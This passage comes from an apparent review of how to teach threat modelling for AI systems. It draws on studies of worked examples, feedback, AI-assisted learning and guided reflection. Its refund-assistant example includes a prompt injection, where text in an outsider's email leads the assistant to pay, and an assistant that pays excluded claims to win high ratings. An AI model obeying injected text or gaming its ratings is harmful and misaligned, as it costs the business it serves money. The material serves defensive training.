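None of the experts checked their threat models for gaps. When they reviewed their work, they considered which risks remained, who should be responsible for them and which remedies mattered most for safety. The exercises were short and involved no colleagues or company procedures, so the experts may check more carefully at work. Still, long experience evidently doesn't make this check automatic, which is a good reason to teach it.

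Beginners need a procedure for deciding where to look next much more than the experts did, because the experts could draw on years of remembered failures. One expert who knew nothing about surgical robots still suspected that an open network port might expose the operating system, because manufacturers often leave ports open for updates. Thompson and colleagues didn't measure whether flexible analyses found more threats than orderly ones, so their study doesn't show that beginners should skip around as the experts did.

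Open-source developers have the same flexibility but often lack the security background. Kaur, Powers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 of them for *Threat modeling is very formal, it's very technical* and found that almost all considered threats only as they came to mind. A few applied standard protections without identifying any threat that called for them. About half thought their approach was good enough, even though it might not cover everything.

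Some of these developers had sensible reasons to avoid structured methods. Volunteers have little time, and someone who has never seen an attack can't learn how one works from a category such as "tampering". One developer adopted STRIDE because it had the most public documentation, so good teaching materials might lead more people to use a method, although the interviews can't show whether those people would find more threats.

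### Taught or caught

Practitioners disagree about whether people should learn threat modelling in a course or by taking part in it. Adam Shostack, a trainer and one of STRIDE's pioneers, favours courses. He makes his case in *Better Taught Than Caught!* (Shostack + Friends), a reply to a post by Chris Romeo, who by Shostack's account wanted people to pass the skill on informally.

Shostack objects to informal lessons mainly because they get distorted as people pass them on. Learners then search the web to fill the gaps and find conflicting advice, often under different names. Newcomers with no security knowledge suffer most, because they can't tell which advice belongs to which method. His course for software architects teaches only one way to answer each of the four basic questions about a system. It takes about a day in person and combines lectures, exercises and discussion. He tries to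 show students within the first half hour that the method finds real problems.

Shostack and Romeo agree on more than the title suggests. Shostack accepts that people learn only by doing, that leading questions help, and that developers don't need lectures on how rival methods relate to one another. He also admits that training is a large part of his business. They disagree about whether someone should plan what learners encounter when they join in, and in what order.

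To check whether training has worked, Shostack suggests surveys, observation and tools that test whether different teams' threat models are similar. Similar models would show that the training had been passed on consistently, but not that it was good, because teams that learn the same method can miss the same threats, as happened in the Carnegie Mellon study.

Planned teaching can be as short as a game of Elevation of Privilege, Shostack's card game, which takes about an hour. *Fast, Cheap, Good* (Shostack, 2022) argues that beginners need more procedure than experts do, but that procedures tend to stifle creativity. The game is meant to give players some procedure while leaving room for creativity. Its cards have six suits, one for each STRIDE category, and each card hints at a possible attack. Players take turns applying the hints to a diagram of their own system, so even those who know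 little about security have to contribute, and they can ask questions as they play.

Another game he describes, Security Fictions, takes 15 to 60 minutes. A facilitator plays an enemy of the system, such as someone trying to find a user's location, and an engineer plays an insider who helps the enemy. In a small trial, software developers enjoyed the game and came up with realistic threats, including one based on a misleading user interface feature.

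Shostack thinks such games work because many flaws are easy to find with modest knowledge of security and of the system, which leaves experts free to look for the difficult ones. The evidence for this is mostly anecdotes and small trials, and he presents the idea partly as a thought experiment.

The New York study can't settle the dispute, because its participants had a planned class, practised on their own jobs and then discussed their results with colleagues. A fairer test would randomly assign new staff either to a short course or to the same number of hours sitting in on experts' sessions, then have everyone analyse an unfamiliar system alone. Informal learning is also harder to arrange for AI red teams, because it requires experienced colleagues, and many of the practitioners Ren and colleagues interviewed were new to the work themselves.

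## Experiments on worked examples and practice

A trainer planning a course in threat modelling has to decide whether learners should begin by studying finished threat models or writing their own. Educational psychologists have compared these two ways of starting since the 1980s, mostly in school mathematics, where answers are easy to check. They have run fewer experiments on ill-defined tasks, which are much closer to threat modelling.

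### Why examples might help beginners

The usual argument for worked examples comes from cognitive load theory, which starts from the limits of working memory, the small amount of information a person can hold in mind and use at one time. A beginner solving an unfamiliar problem has to keep track of the goal, the steps taken so far and several possible next moves. Doing so uses up working memory that the beginner needs for learning, such as noticing why one move worked and another didn't. The beginner may eventually reach the answer and still have little idea how to solve the next problem.

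A worked example removes the need to search for a solution, so the learner can concentrate on each step and the reason for it. The learner gradually builds up schemas, which are remembered patterns that link a type of problem to a way of solving it. Experts have many schemas, so they search much less.

Renkl (2023), in *Using Worked Examples for Ill-Structured Learning Content*, adds that overwhelmed beginners fall back on superficial strategies, such as copying the solution to an earlier problem and changing the numbers. In threat modelling, a beginner might take an entry from a catalogue and insert the words "refund assistant". The result could be a valid threat, but the beginner would be no better at telling valid threats from invalid ones.

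### Algebra and other mathematics

Sweller and Cooper reported five experiments on algebra in *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (1985). The first compared school and university students. The more experienced students were better at remembering equations and at distinguishing equations that looked alike but needed different solutions, as one would expect if they had more schemas.

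In the other four experiments, students needed much less time to study worked examples than to solve conventional problems. Those who had studied examples then solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the paper, students in the fifth experiment who had studied examples took roughly half as long on similar problems and made a fifth as many errors.

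However, the benefit was limited to problems with the same structure as the examples. Suppose a student studies how to find *a* in (a + b)/c = d by multiplying both sides by *c* and then subtracting *b*. She would probably be quick to find *p* in (p + q)/r = s, but she might do no better than anyone else on a/b + c = d, even though it needs the same two operations in the opposite order. Sweller and Cooper concluded that beginners may need considerable practice with a wider range of problems before they can extract general rules.

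If the same is true of threat modelling, a course's first examples should include accidents and systems that pursue the wrong goal, as well as attacks.

Later research supports the basic finding in mathematics. In *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance*, Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues (2023) combined 181 effect sizes from 55 studies and found an average effect of 0.48. According to the University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, the comparison was with more standard methods, such as solving practice problems. If scores follow a bell curve, the average student who studied examples did better than about 68 per cent of students taught by those methods.

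Two of the meta-analysis's other results are surprising. Correct examples alone had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. Examples also helped less when they came with prompts for self-explanation. Both results come from comparing groups of studies that may have differed in other ways, such as how much time students had, so they are weaker evidence than the overall average.

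### Tasks with no single right answer

Researchers have tried worked examples for many ill-defined tasks, which Renkl calls ill-structured, including medical diagnosis, essay writing, negotiation and recognising designers' styles. Rourke argued in *Cognitive Load Theory, Visual Literacy and Teaching Design History* that well-designed examples would help beginners recognise these styles, and Renkl counts a 2009 study by Rourke and Sweller among the tests of the idea. But recognising a style is more like sorting threats into categories than coming up with the threats.

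Legal reasoning is a closer comparison, because a lawyer has to find the relevant facts in a messy situation and explain how they lead to a conclusion. Nievelstein, van Gog and colleagues (2013), in *The worked example and expertise reversal effect in less structured tasks*, gave beginning and advanced law students one of four kinds of support for reasoning about cases:

- a description of the general steps to take
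- worked examples
- worked examples that included the steps
- no support

Both beginners and advanced students learned more from worked examples than from solving problems. The researchers had suspected this because loosely structured tasks take longer to master, so examples could stay useful for longer.

Schworm and Renkl (2007), in *Learning argumentation skills through the use of prompts for self-explaining examples*, taught argumentation to 71 student teachers using example arguments about subjects such as stem-cell research. The four conditions differed in whether prompts asked learners to explain the examples to themselves, and in what the prompts were about. The examples taught learners facts about argumentation, but their skill at arguing improved only with prompts that directed their attention to the principles of argumentation. With about 18 people in each condition, the experiment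 could reliably detect only large differences.

This seems to conflict with the mathematics results, where prompts made examples less effective. One possible reason is that an argument about stem cells is interesting in itself, so a learner can follow it without noticing its structure, while an equation has much less to distract them. Renkl explains the difficulty by distinguishing the learning domain, which is the skill the course teaches (such as arguing), from the exemplifying domain, which is the example's subject (such as stem cells). In ill-structured tasks, learners have to understand both.

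In threat modelling, the skill is building the threat model, and the exemplifying domain is the system being analysed. Renkl recommends an easy exemplifying domain, because learners who know little about the domain tend to learn less of the skill. A shop's refunds should be easy enough for most people, but an AI system that designs biology lab experiments would be a poor first example for a linguist. If a course has to use such a system, the trainer should explain how it works before showing a threat model of it. The New York instructor's choice of the Death Star makes sense for the same reason, at least for learners who have seen *Star Wars*.

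Prompts should also focus on the skill being taught. Renkl reports that prompts about the subject of an example hampered learning about argumentation. For threat modeling, "Why is this a path and not just a harm?" is a better prompt than "How do shops check who owns an order?", which makes the learner think about shops.

A trainer also has to decide whether to include the reasons for each step. Sozio (2024), in *Investigating Process Oriented and Product Oriented Worked Examples*, calls examples that include them "process oriented". These help learners who can't work out the reasons alone. But Schworm and Renkl's earlier study, *Learning by Solved Example Problems*, found that supplying explanations reduced learners' own attempts to explain. A sensible compromise would be to ask learners for their reasons before showing them the trainer's.

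The medium probably matters less. Renkl describes an experiment by Hefter and colleagues in which people learned as much about argumentation from text or a graphic novel as from video, and in less time. Since threat models are usually written documents, a course can use written examples and save the cost of filming.

These results make it likely that examples would help people write better individual threats. They are less useful for judging whether examples would help people find more threats, because a threat modeller has to think of the cases as well as analyse them. Law students are given a case to analyse, and students of argumentation are given a question to argue about.

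### Fading

Learners eventually have to work without the example, and fading is a way to get them there gradually. The three threats to the refund assistant could become a short sequence in which the trainer removes more fields each time:

| Field | Example 1: outsider | Example 2: accident | Example 3: the system itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset or harm | The shop pays refunds it does not owe | The shop pays one refund twice | The shop pays claims that its policy excludes |
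| Actor | A dishonest stranger | An honest customer | The assistant, in pursuit of high ratings |
| Access and ability | Can send email | Can send email | (blank) |
| Path | The assistant treats text in a message as an instruction and pays | Two messages about one order become two claims | (blank) |
| Existing safeguard | £100 limit; order lookup | Record of past refunds | (blank) |
| Assumptions | The assistant can pay without proof of ownership | (blank) | (blank) |
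| Test | Send invalid claims to a copy with no real money | (blank) | (blank) |

The learner studies the first example, which is complete, and explains why each entry belongs in its field. In the second example, the learner supplies the assumptions and a test, then compares them with the trainer's version. The third example leaves five fields blank. The learner could then receive a description of a hotel-booking assistant and an empty table.

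Removing the last fields first is sensible because a test depends on the path and assumptions that come before it, but it is unknown whether this is the best order for threat modelling. The blanks should also make learners practise the skill being taught. Renkl reports that when students were learning to write mathematical proofs, having to fill in missing geometric expressions harmed their learning. The blanks made them work on geometry instead of proof. Similarly, leaving out the £100 limit would test only whether the learner remembered a fact about the shop.

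A more serious limitation of this sequence is that every example gives the learner the harm. A person could get very good at completing rows and still miss most of the threats to a new system, as the students at Leuven did. A trainer could also fade the list of threats, for example by providing all twelve threats for one system, eight of twelve for the next, and none for the third.

Fading has some experimental support. A common complaint about research on worked examples was that it compared them with unsupported problem solving, which is an easy method to beat. *The Worked-Example Effect: Not an Artefact of Lousy Control Conditions* (2009) instead used a Cognitive Tutor, a computer program that helps students while they solve problems, as the comparison. In two experiments, students whose version of the program included faded examples needed less time to learn. They reached a similar level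 of skill and understanding in the first experiment, and understood the ideas more deeply in the second.

### When examples stop helping

Help that suits a beginner can hold back someone more skilled, a pattern known as expertise reversal. People who already have a schema don't need the explanation in a worked example, but they still have to read it and reconcile it with what they know. Kalyuga, Rikers and Paas note in *Educational Implications of Expertise Reversal Effects in Learning and Performance* (2012) that experienced trainees may learn less than expected from instruction that works very well for beginners.

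A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues combined 60 studies and 176 effect sizes on the subject. *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain blog post for teachers, discusses the meta-analysis and how extra support may affect motivation. The support may make a beginner feel more competent but an expert feel less free to work independently.

Nievelstein and colleagues found no such reversal among their law students, even though the advanced group knew significantly more. Threat modelling may be similar, because it also takes a long time to master. Which skill a person is expert in also matters. The New York employees were experienced in security but new to threat modelling methods, so they probably needed no explanation of what a network sensor does, but could still learn from a complete example of the method.

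A trainer could check this before the course by asking each person to write two threats to a simple system. Someone who already states a possible path and a workable test could skip to the later examples, whatever their job title.

### Trying the problem first

Some researchers think that learners should attempt a problem before being taught how to solve it. The learning scientist Manu Kapur calls this productive failure. The attempt usually fails, but it makes learners recall what they already know and notice what they don't. This should lead them to pay more attention to the parts of the solution that they couldn't produce. Cognitive load theorists would answer that searching for a solution may overload beginners too much for them to notice anything useful.

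The two views predict different results for different learners and goals. Studying examples first should work better when learners have no idea how to begin, or when they need to carry out a fixed procedure correctly. Attempting a problem first should work better when learners know enough to produce several partial answers, the aim is to understand why a method works, and a teacher then compares those answers with a good one. Without that comparison, learners may practise their mistakes.

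Beginners in threat modelling can make a useful attempt at finding threats, since almost anyone can suggest a few ways a refund assistant might go wrong. Far fewer could write out the assumptions and a test without seeing how. A course could therefore give learners ten minutes to list whatever worries them, and then show the worked example.

Starting with a list also records people's ideas before the example influences them. If a learner lists double payments but writes only about fraud after seeing an example of fraud, the trainer can point out the change. This doesn't prove that the mixed order works better, but a trainer could easily test it by reversing the order for half of a class.

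The better results for correct examples in mathematics don't settle the dispute, because studying someone else's mistake differs from making one's own and finding out why it was wrong.

### How much practice, and what kind

Renkl regards most example-based lessons in complex skills as only a start, with much more teaching needed afterwards. Legal training again gives an idea of how long that might take. In *Development of legal expertise*, Glöckner, Towfigh and Traxler (2013) analysed 71,405 observations from a one-year period in which advanced law students begin practising on complex cases. Performance kept rising with the number of practice exams students took, although each additional exam helped slightly less than the one before.

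Some of that improvement may have come from other teaching during the year, and the students who took the most practice exams may have been the most motivated. Still, the steady rise suggests that one or two exercises at the end of a threat modelling course are too few. Many of the courses and workshops in earlier sections had only that many.

The kind of practice matters as well. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for training in which the learner works on one weakness, using tasks a teacher has chosen because they are slightly too difficult, then gets prompt feedback and tries again. Psychologists disagree about how much such practice explains the difference between experts and other people, partly because more talented people may also choose to practise more.

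Someone who writes vague paths could take ten valid threats, write only the path for each, and have a trainer mark any step that couldn't happen. The learner could then correct those paths and try ten more. This would be a better exercise than writing ten threat models without feedback from a trainer, which would not be deliberate practice. Trainers could design similar exercises for rejecting invalid threats or stating what result would count against a threat.

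Ericsson's requirements for deliberate practice suit activities such as music, where a teacher can hear a wrong note. In threat modelling, they suit the parts of the task that have definite answers. Finding missing threats is much harder to practise this way, because the trainer's reference list may be incomplete.

### Learning with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can supply examples and explanations whenever a learner wants them, but it can also do the work that the learner was supposed to learn from. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the effect of AI assistance on 52 Python programmers who were learning Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before.

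Half of the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone had instructions and web search, and had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks as fast as they could. They then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they understood the concepts, could read code and could find errors.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, an effect size of 0.74. That difference is about 15 percentage points, but the paper gives 17. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50 per cent for the AI group and 67 per cent for the other group. With 26 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect size runs from about 0.2 to 1.3, so the true harm could be small or very large. The AI group wasn't significantly faster.

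The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Shen and Tamkin think resolving those errors helped people learn, which fits the argument for productive failure. However, they didn't vary the number of errors separately from access to AI.

They also watched recordings of the AI users and sorted most of them into six groups:

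| How people used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
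| Repeatedly had it find or check for errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, the best scorers may already have been better programmers. The largest high-scoring group did only about as well as people without AI. Careful use seems to have avoided the harm, but there is little sign that it helped anyone learn more.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a similar but weaker pattern with logic puzzles. Their 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues. They first worked alone, then had a 20-minute period when some of them could request help, then worked alone again. Each request revealed the position of one object and carried a penalty of either 0.1 or 0.18 of a point. The "AI" was a simulation that was always right and gave no reasons.

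From the first phase to the last, people with no access to help improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, those with expensive help by 1.66, and those with cheap help by 1.32. The difference between cheap help and none was not significant by the usual standard. Accuracy in the last phase was about the same in all three groups, so the main drawback of cheap help was that people solved the puzzles more slowly.

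Wu and colleagues also measured how long people worked on each puzzle before asking for help. Those who spent a larger share of the time working alone improved more. The number of requests made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for that share and for initial ability. Because people chose when to ask, part of the result might be due to more determined learners working alone for longer. The finding is still a reason to have learners write their own threats before they see any suggestions.

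Larger trials suggest that the problem extends beyond code and puzzles. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI help, but afterwards they did worse alone and were more likely to give up. Giving up early would be especially damaging in threat modelling, because analysts get no signal that their list of threats is incomplete.

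An assistant's design can change the result. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a trial in which students with an AI tutor learned more, in less time, than students in an active-learning class. The tutor's designers made sure students did the reasoning themselves. Similarly, Farsight's users had to edit its suggestions themselves, which may be why they kept some of their gains without the tool.

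A threat modelling course could have its assistant ask "What would have to be true for this to work?" and withhold its own list until the learner has finished. Learners could easily open another chatbot, though. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

Homework is a poor measure of what people have learned when they can use an AI assistant to do it. Yao (2026), who studied the records of 10,419 competitive programmers in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, points out that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while acquiring different amounts of skill. Wu and colleagues likewise found that people's results with help overestimated how well they would do alone. A trainer who wants to know whether someone can write a threat model should therefore watch that person analyse an unfamiliar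 system without an assistant, even if the job will allow one.

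## Experiments on feedback and guided reflection

After a learner writes a threat model, a trainer can say how good it was, explain what was wrong with it, or ask questions that help the learner find the problems. Feedback usually helps, but it can also make people worse at a task. A score alone is least useful when many things could have caused the result.

### When feedback makes people worse

*The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), a meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi, combined 607 effect sizes from 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance on average, with an effect size of 0.41, but in more than a third of cases people did worse with feedback than without it. Sampling error couldn't explain this. Whether people heard about their successes or their failures made no difference on average.

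Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that feedback can direct people's attention to the details of a task, to how hard they are trying, or to what the result implies about them as a person. They argue that feedback helps less the closer attention gets to the self. A learner who hears that she came fourteenth out of fifteen may spend the next exercise worrying about her ability. If she hears instead that her third threat is impossible because the refund assistant can't change a delivery address, she knows what to correct. Kluger and DeNisi called their theory preliminary, and they tested it by comparing groups of studies that may have differed in other ways too.

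If they are right, leaderboards at public red-teaming events are a poor teaching tool. Leaderboards are cheap to run and entertaining, but most participants learn from them only that someone else did better.

### Which feedback helps most

Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, combined 994 effect sizes from 435 studies in education. After they removed 35 extreme results, the average effect was 0.48. It varied considerably with the amount of information in the feedback:

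| Feedback | What the learner receives | Number of effects | Average effect | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward or punishment | A pleasant or unpleasant consequence, with very little information | 39 | 0.24 | 0.06 to 0.43 |
| Corrective | Whether the answer was right, typically with the correct answer | 238 | 0.46 | 0.39 to 0.55 |
| High-information | The same, plus help with monitoring one's own work | 42 | 0.99 | 0.82 to 1.15 |

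If scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.99 means that the average student with high-information feedback did better than about 84 per cent of the comparison group. For corrective feedback, the figure is about 68 per cent. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback is most effective when it helps students understand why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

The true advantage is probably smaller than the table suggests. The researchers classified studies from their abstracts, and the three kinds of feedback account for only 319 of the 959 effects that remained. Effects were larger in journal articles (0.49) than in dissertations (0.36), which suggests that trials with weak results often go unpublished. Effects were also larger in studies that only compared students before and after feedback (0.63) than in studies with a control group (0.42).

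The categories don't quite match a threat modelling trainer's choices. Corrective feedback typically includes the correct answer, and no trainer has a complete list of the threats to a real system. A score without an answer therefore gives learners less information than most students in the middle row received.

High-information feedback includes help with judging one's own work, which trainers could easily add. Before showing the reference list, a trainer could ask learners to guess their recall. A learner who guesses 0.8 and scores 0.35 finds out that she stops looking too soon. The students at Leuven, who seemed overconfident and missed most of the threats on the list, might have benefited from this.

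*A meta-analysis of the effects of context, content, and task factors* (Brummer, de Boer and colleagues, 2024) found that when students receive feedback through computers, even telling them only whether they were right or wrong was better than giving no feedback. A trainer who has no time to explain an answer should probably still mark it right or wrong.

### Why a score teaches so little

Outcome feedback works well when learners can trace the result to one decision, which is rarely possible in threat modelling. Suppose a threat is valid only if its path is possible, no existing safeguard blocks it, and its assumptions are true. A learner who is told only that her threat is invalid can't tell which condition or conditions failed. She may rewrite a good path when the real problem was a safeguard she hadn't noticed.

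A score for a whole list, such as a recall of 0.4, is even harder to use, because the learner can't tell which threats she missed or why.

A single test of an AI system can easily miss a real fault by chance, which makes the problem worse. The learner may then discard a valid threat, while a test may happen to confirm a classmate's badly reasoned threat and so reinforce the bad reasoning.

Psychologists have studied this problem through multiple-cue probability learning, in which people predict an outcome from several clues, none of which is reliable alone. A bibliography on the Brunswik Society's website (2022) distinguishes outcome feedback, given after each attempt, from cognitive feedback, given after a batch of attempts. Cognitive feedback describes how the task works and how the learner has been making judgements.

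In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues divide cognitive feedback into three parts. Task information describes how the clues relate to the outcome, cognitive information describes how the learner has been using those clues, and functional validity information describes how well the learner's judgements fit the task. An earlier review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor suggested that task information was the part that improved performance.

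In a threat modelling course, task information would be a statement such as "Assistants that read strangers' messages and can also spend money are often open to fraud", and cognitive information would be one such as "You nearly always write about outsiders". This research suggests that trainers should explain how systems fail before concentrating on learners' habits. But the comparison is loose, because the experimenters give participants the clues, while a threat modeller has to notice them.

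When the clues in these experiments are categories rather than quantities, giving people feedback beyond the outcome itself has often made no difference or even done harm. *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning* reports three experiments in which it did help, provided it let people work out which way each clue pointed. For the refund assistant, that might mean telling learners whether a long purchase history makes a false claim more or less likely before asking them to weigh it against other clues.

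### Whether experience is enough

Many red-teamers learn on the job, so it matters whether they can learn the skill that way. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out when people should trust a professional's intuition. Kahneman had studied errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable clues, and people must have enough opportunity to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

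Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a broad consensus since the 1990s that expert judgment develops only where useful cues are available and people soon learn whether they were right. A nurse on a children's ward can meet both conditions, because sick infants show early signs of infection and she soon finds out whether she judged them correctly. Someone who picks individual stocks meets neither, since the price already reflects any useful public information. The environment needn't be fully predictable, as poker players can become highly skilled even though a good bet often loses.

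Threat modelling partly meets the first condition. Some warning signs recur across systems, such as text from an outsider reaching a tool that can make payments. But AI systems change quickly, and a lesson about one model may be wrong for its successor.

The second condition is a much bigger problem, because most threats never occur. Suppose one analyst thinks a certain theft has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, and another thinks the chance is 5 per cent. The chance of five years passing without a theft is 95 per cent if the first analyst is right, and still 77 per cent if the second is. Five years without a theft therefore do little to show which of them has better judgement. If the organisation has added a safeguard in the meantime, nobody can easily tell whether it worked or there was never any danger.

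Threats that analysts miss may not be discovered either. The shop could overpay customers for years if nobody compares its refunds with its policy.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. A red team can make a similar mistake. If it tests only the threats on its own list, it will find only faults that are on the list, and the list will look complete even if it isn't.

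Kahneman and Klein also point out that professionals are often expert in one part of their job but not another. A red-teamer gets quick feedback on how she words her attacks, but rarely finds out whether she chose the right target. Her earned confidence in her wording may easily carry over to her choice of targets, so it is a poor guide to whether she chooses them well. Ten years of red-teaming is therefore better evidence that someone can break a chatbot than that they can write a good threat model.

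### Feedback after a cyber exercise

Trainers can make feedback quicker and clearer by staging the events that trainees respond to. In a cyber defence exercise, teams protect an artificial network while other people attack it. The organisers know what the attackers did, so they could tell each team what it missed, but the teams may wait weeks to find out.

Vykopal, Ošlejšek and colleagues (2018), in *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises*, looked at how existing exercises end. Most have some form of after-action review, in which participants go over what happened, why, and what they should do differently. Locked Shields, a large annual exercise run by a NATO-affiliated centre in Estonia, is followed immediately by a short summary session and a month later by a workshop with detailed feedback, which some participants don't attend. After the Baltic Cyber Shield exercise in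 2010, only the team leaders took part in the review the next day. Researchers used logs, surveys and observers' reports from that exercise to study the teams, but didn't describe using them to give feedback.

Vykopal and colleagues tried faster feedback at a two-day exercise in the Czech Republic in May 2017. Twenty professionals in five teams defended the networks of a fictional railway administration. The attackers followed a fixed script so that each team faced about the same difficulty. Teams started with 100,000 points and lost points for successful attacks and unavailable services. They could also gain or lose points for their answers to requests from users, the media and others.

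During the exercise the teams saw only a scoreboard. The two best teams finished with almost the same total for different reasons:

| Source of points | Team 1 | Team 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Availability of services | 91,843 | 92,230 |
| Successful attacks | −8,500 | −5,000 |
| Official and media requests | 9,000 | 3,600 |
| Users' requests | −1,100 | −400 |
| Total | 91,243 | 90,430 |

Team 5 was better at stopping attacks and Team 1 was better at communicating, so they needed to practise different things. Neither could have learned this from its total. Even the separate figures don't show which attacks succeeded or how.

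About half an hour after the exercise ended, each team received an interactive timeline of its score. Coloured dots marked penalties and awards. Learners could point to a dot to read the reason for it, and click to record, for example, whether they had recognised an attack at the time. They had ten minutes with the timeline before a short survey and a 15-minute debriefing.

The researchers logged the mouse movements and clicks of 18 learners, who spent between 1 minute 22 seconds and 8 minutes 27 seconds on the timeline. Seven of them recorded something about their own actions. In the survey, 13 learners rated the usefulness of the timeline's feedback at an average of 3.53 out of 5. Team 1 rated it only 2.5, perhaps because its members already knew what they had done wrong, though they also spent the longest looking at it. Three teams wanted more detail, in effect asking for explanatory feedback.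 They could see what had happened but wanted to know "how it happened".

These are measures of interest, and nobody measured skill. Every team got the timeline, and no team defended a second network afterwards, so the study can't show whether anyone learned from the timeline. The organisers could test this by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the teams and then having every team face new attacks. But the event is expensive and has only five teams, so they would have to repeat it for years to get a clear answer. A threat modelling exercise needs only a system description and a few hours, so a trainer could run the same comparison much more cheaply.

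An after-action review also needs an event to review, and threat modellers often have none. A trainer can use a known incident instead. Learners could analyse the system as it was before the incident and then read what happened. The review should cover the threats they considered and rejected as well as the one that occurred, because an incident can seem obvious once people know about it.

### Guided reflection

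Guided reflection doesn't need an incident or an expert's answer, which makes it attractive for threat modelling. Medical teachers use a version of it in which trainees question their own first diagnosis. Here is how the steps might look for an imaginary patient and for the refund assistant:

| Step | Medical trainee | Threat modeller |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the first answer that comes to mind | Pneumonia | Fraud by outsiders is the main danger |
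| List what supports it | Fever and cough | Anyone can email the assistant |
| List what counts against it | Clear chest X-ray | £100 limit; the assistant looks up each order |
| Name alternatives and list the evidence for and against each | Influenza; a blood clot in the lung | Double payments; refunds that raise ratings |
| Rank all the answers again | Influenza first | Refunds that raise ratings first |

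Trials of this procedure in medicine have had mixed results, and in some it made no difference. Part of the disagreement is about why doctors make mistakes. If the cause is haste, reflection should help, because doctors already have the knowledge and need only stop and use it. Reflection will help much less if they don't know enough, because a doctor who has never heard of a disease can't name it as an alternative.

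Haste causes some errors. Kahneman and Klein describe a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of the students at some of America's best universities got the price of the ball wrong, as did about 90 per cent at somewhat less selective ones. The ball costs 5 cents. The answer that springs to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The students who got it wrong could all do the arithmetic but hadn't checked their answer.

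Solving another puzzle in the same paper is more like searching for threats. People have to find one word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few of them think of "sky", but everyone recognises it as correct. Similarly, a learner who forgot that an honest customer might be paid twice would probably agree at once that it could happen. She has the knowledge, but telling her to slow down may not bring it to mind.

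For this reason, guided reflection will probably improve precision more than recall. Listing the evidence against a threat is a good way to discover that it's impossible. To find missing threats, learners need questions that suggest new places to look, such as "What could an honest customer do that would cost the shop money?" This is much more useful than asking "Have you missed anything?"

Such questions can also narrow the search. When researchers first ask whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, people think of Mercedes and BMWs, and their estimates of the average price go up. A question about fraud will probably make people think of more fraud, so trainers should vary their questions.

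Kahneman and Klein recommend a related exercise, Klein's premortem, for teams that are about to carry out a plan. It has four steps:

1. The team describes the plan.
2. Everyone imagines that it has been a disaster.
3. Each person takes two minutes to write down all the reasons it failed.
4. A facilitator goes round the table collecting reasons, beginning with the leader.

In a premortem, the shop's staff might imagine that the refund assistant has lost £50,000 in its first year and write down how. Kahneman and Klein cite research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington for the idea that people think of more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. The exercise also gives people permission to voice doubts that they might keep to themselves once their organisation has committed to a plan, which could be especially valuable in a company about to release a product. But more criticisms aren't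 necessarily better ones, and Kahneman and Klein present the premortem as a promising method without a trial of whether it improves threat models.

### Substitutes for an answer key

Reflection can't show learners everything they missed, so trainers also need to give them something to compare their work with, and the obvious choice is an expert's threat model. People can recognise a good answer that they couldn't produce, so learners should be able to understand the expert's additions and why they matter. Kahneman and Klein mention that chess grandmasters could see the point of Bobby Fischer's or Garry Kasparov's ideas once someone led them through the moves. That supports showing learners the expert's reasoning along with the list of threats, though it isn't evidence that they will later find such threats themselves. Researchers could test this by giving some learners only the list and others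 the reasoning too, much as accounting researchers have done with trainee auditors.

The trainer still has to choose the expert, and long experience and confidence are unreliable guides for the reasons already given. Two or three experts who work separately would be safer than one. When they disagree about a threat, the trainer can use this to show that the threat is debatable.

Feedback based on classmates' threat lists is easier to obtain. In the meta-analysis by Wisniewski and colleagues, feedback from one student to another had an average effect size of 0.85, compared with 0.47 for feedback from teachers. The peer figure is surprisingly high, but it comes from only eight studies with widely varying results, and neither figure is specific to threat modelling. Peers can show each other threats they overlooked, but they are less reliable judges of whether a threat is valid, especially if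 they are all beginners.

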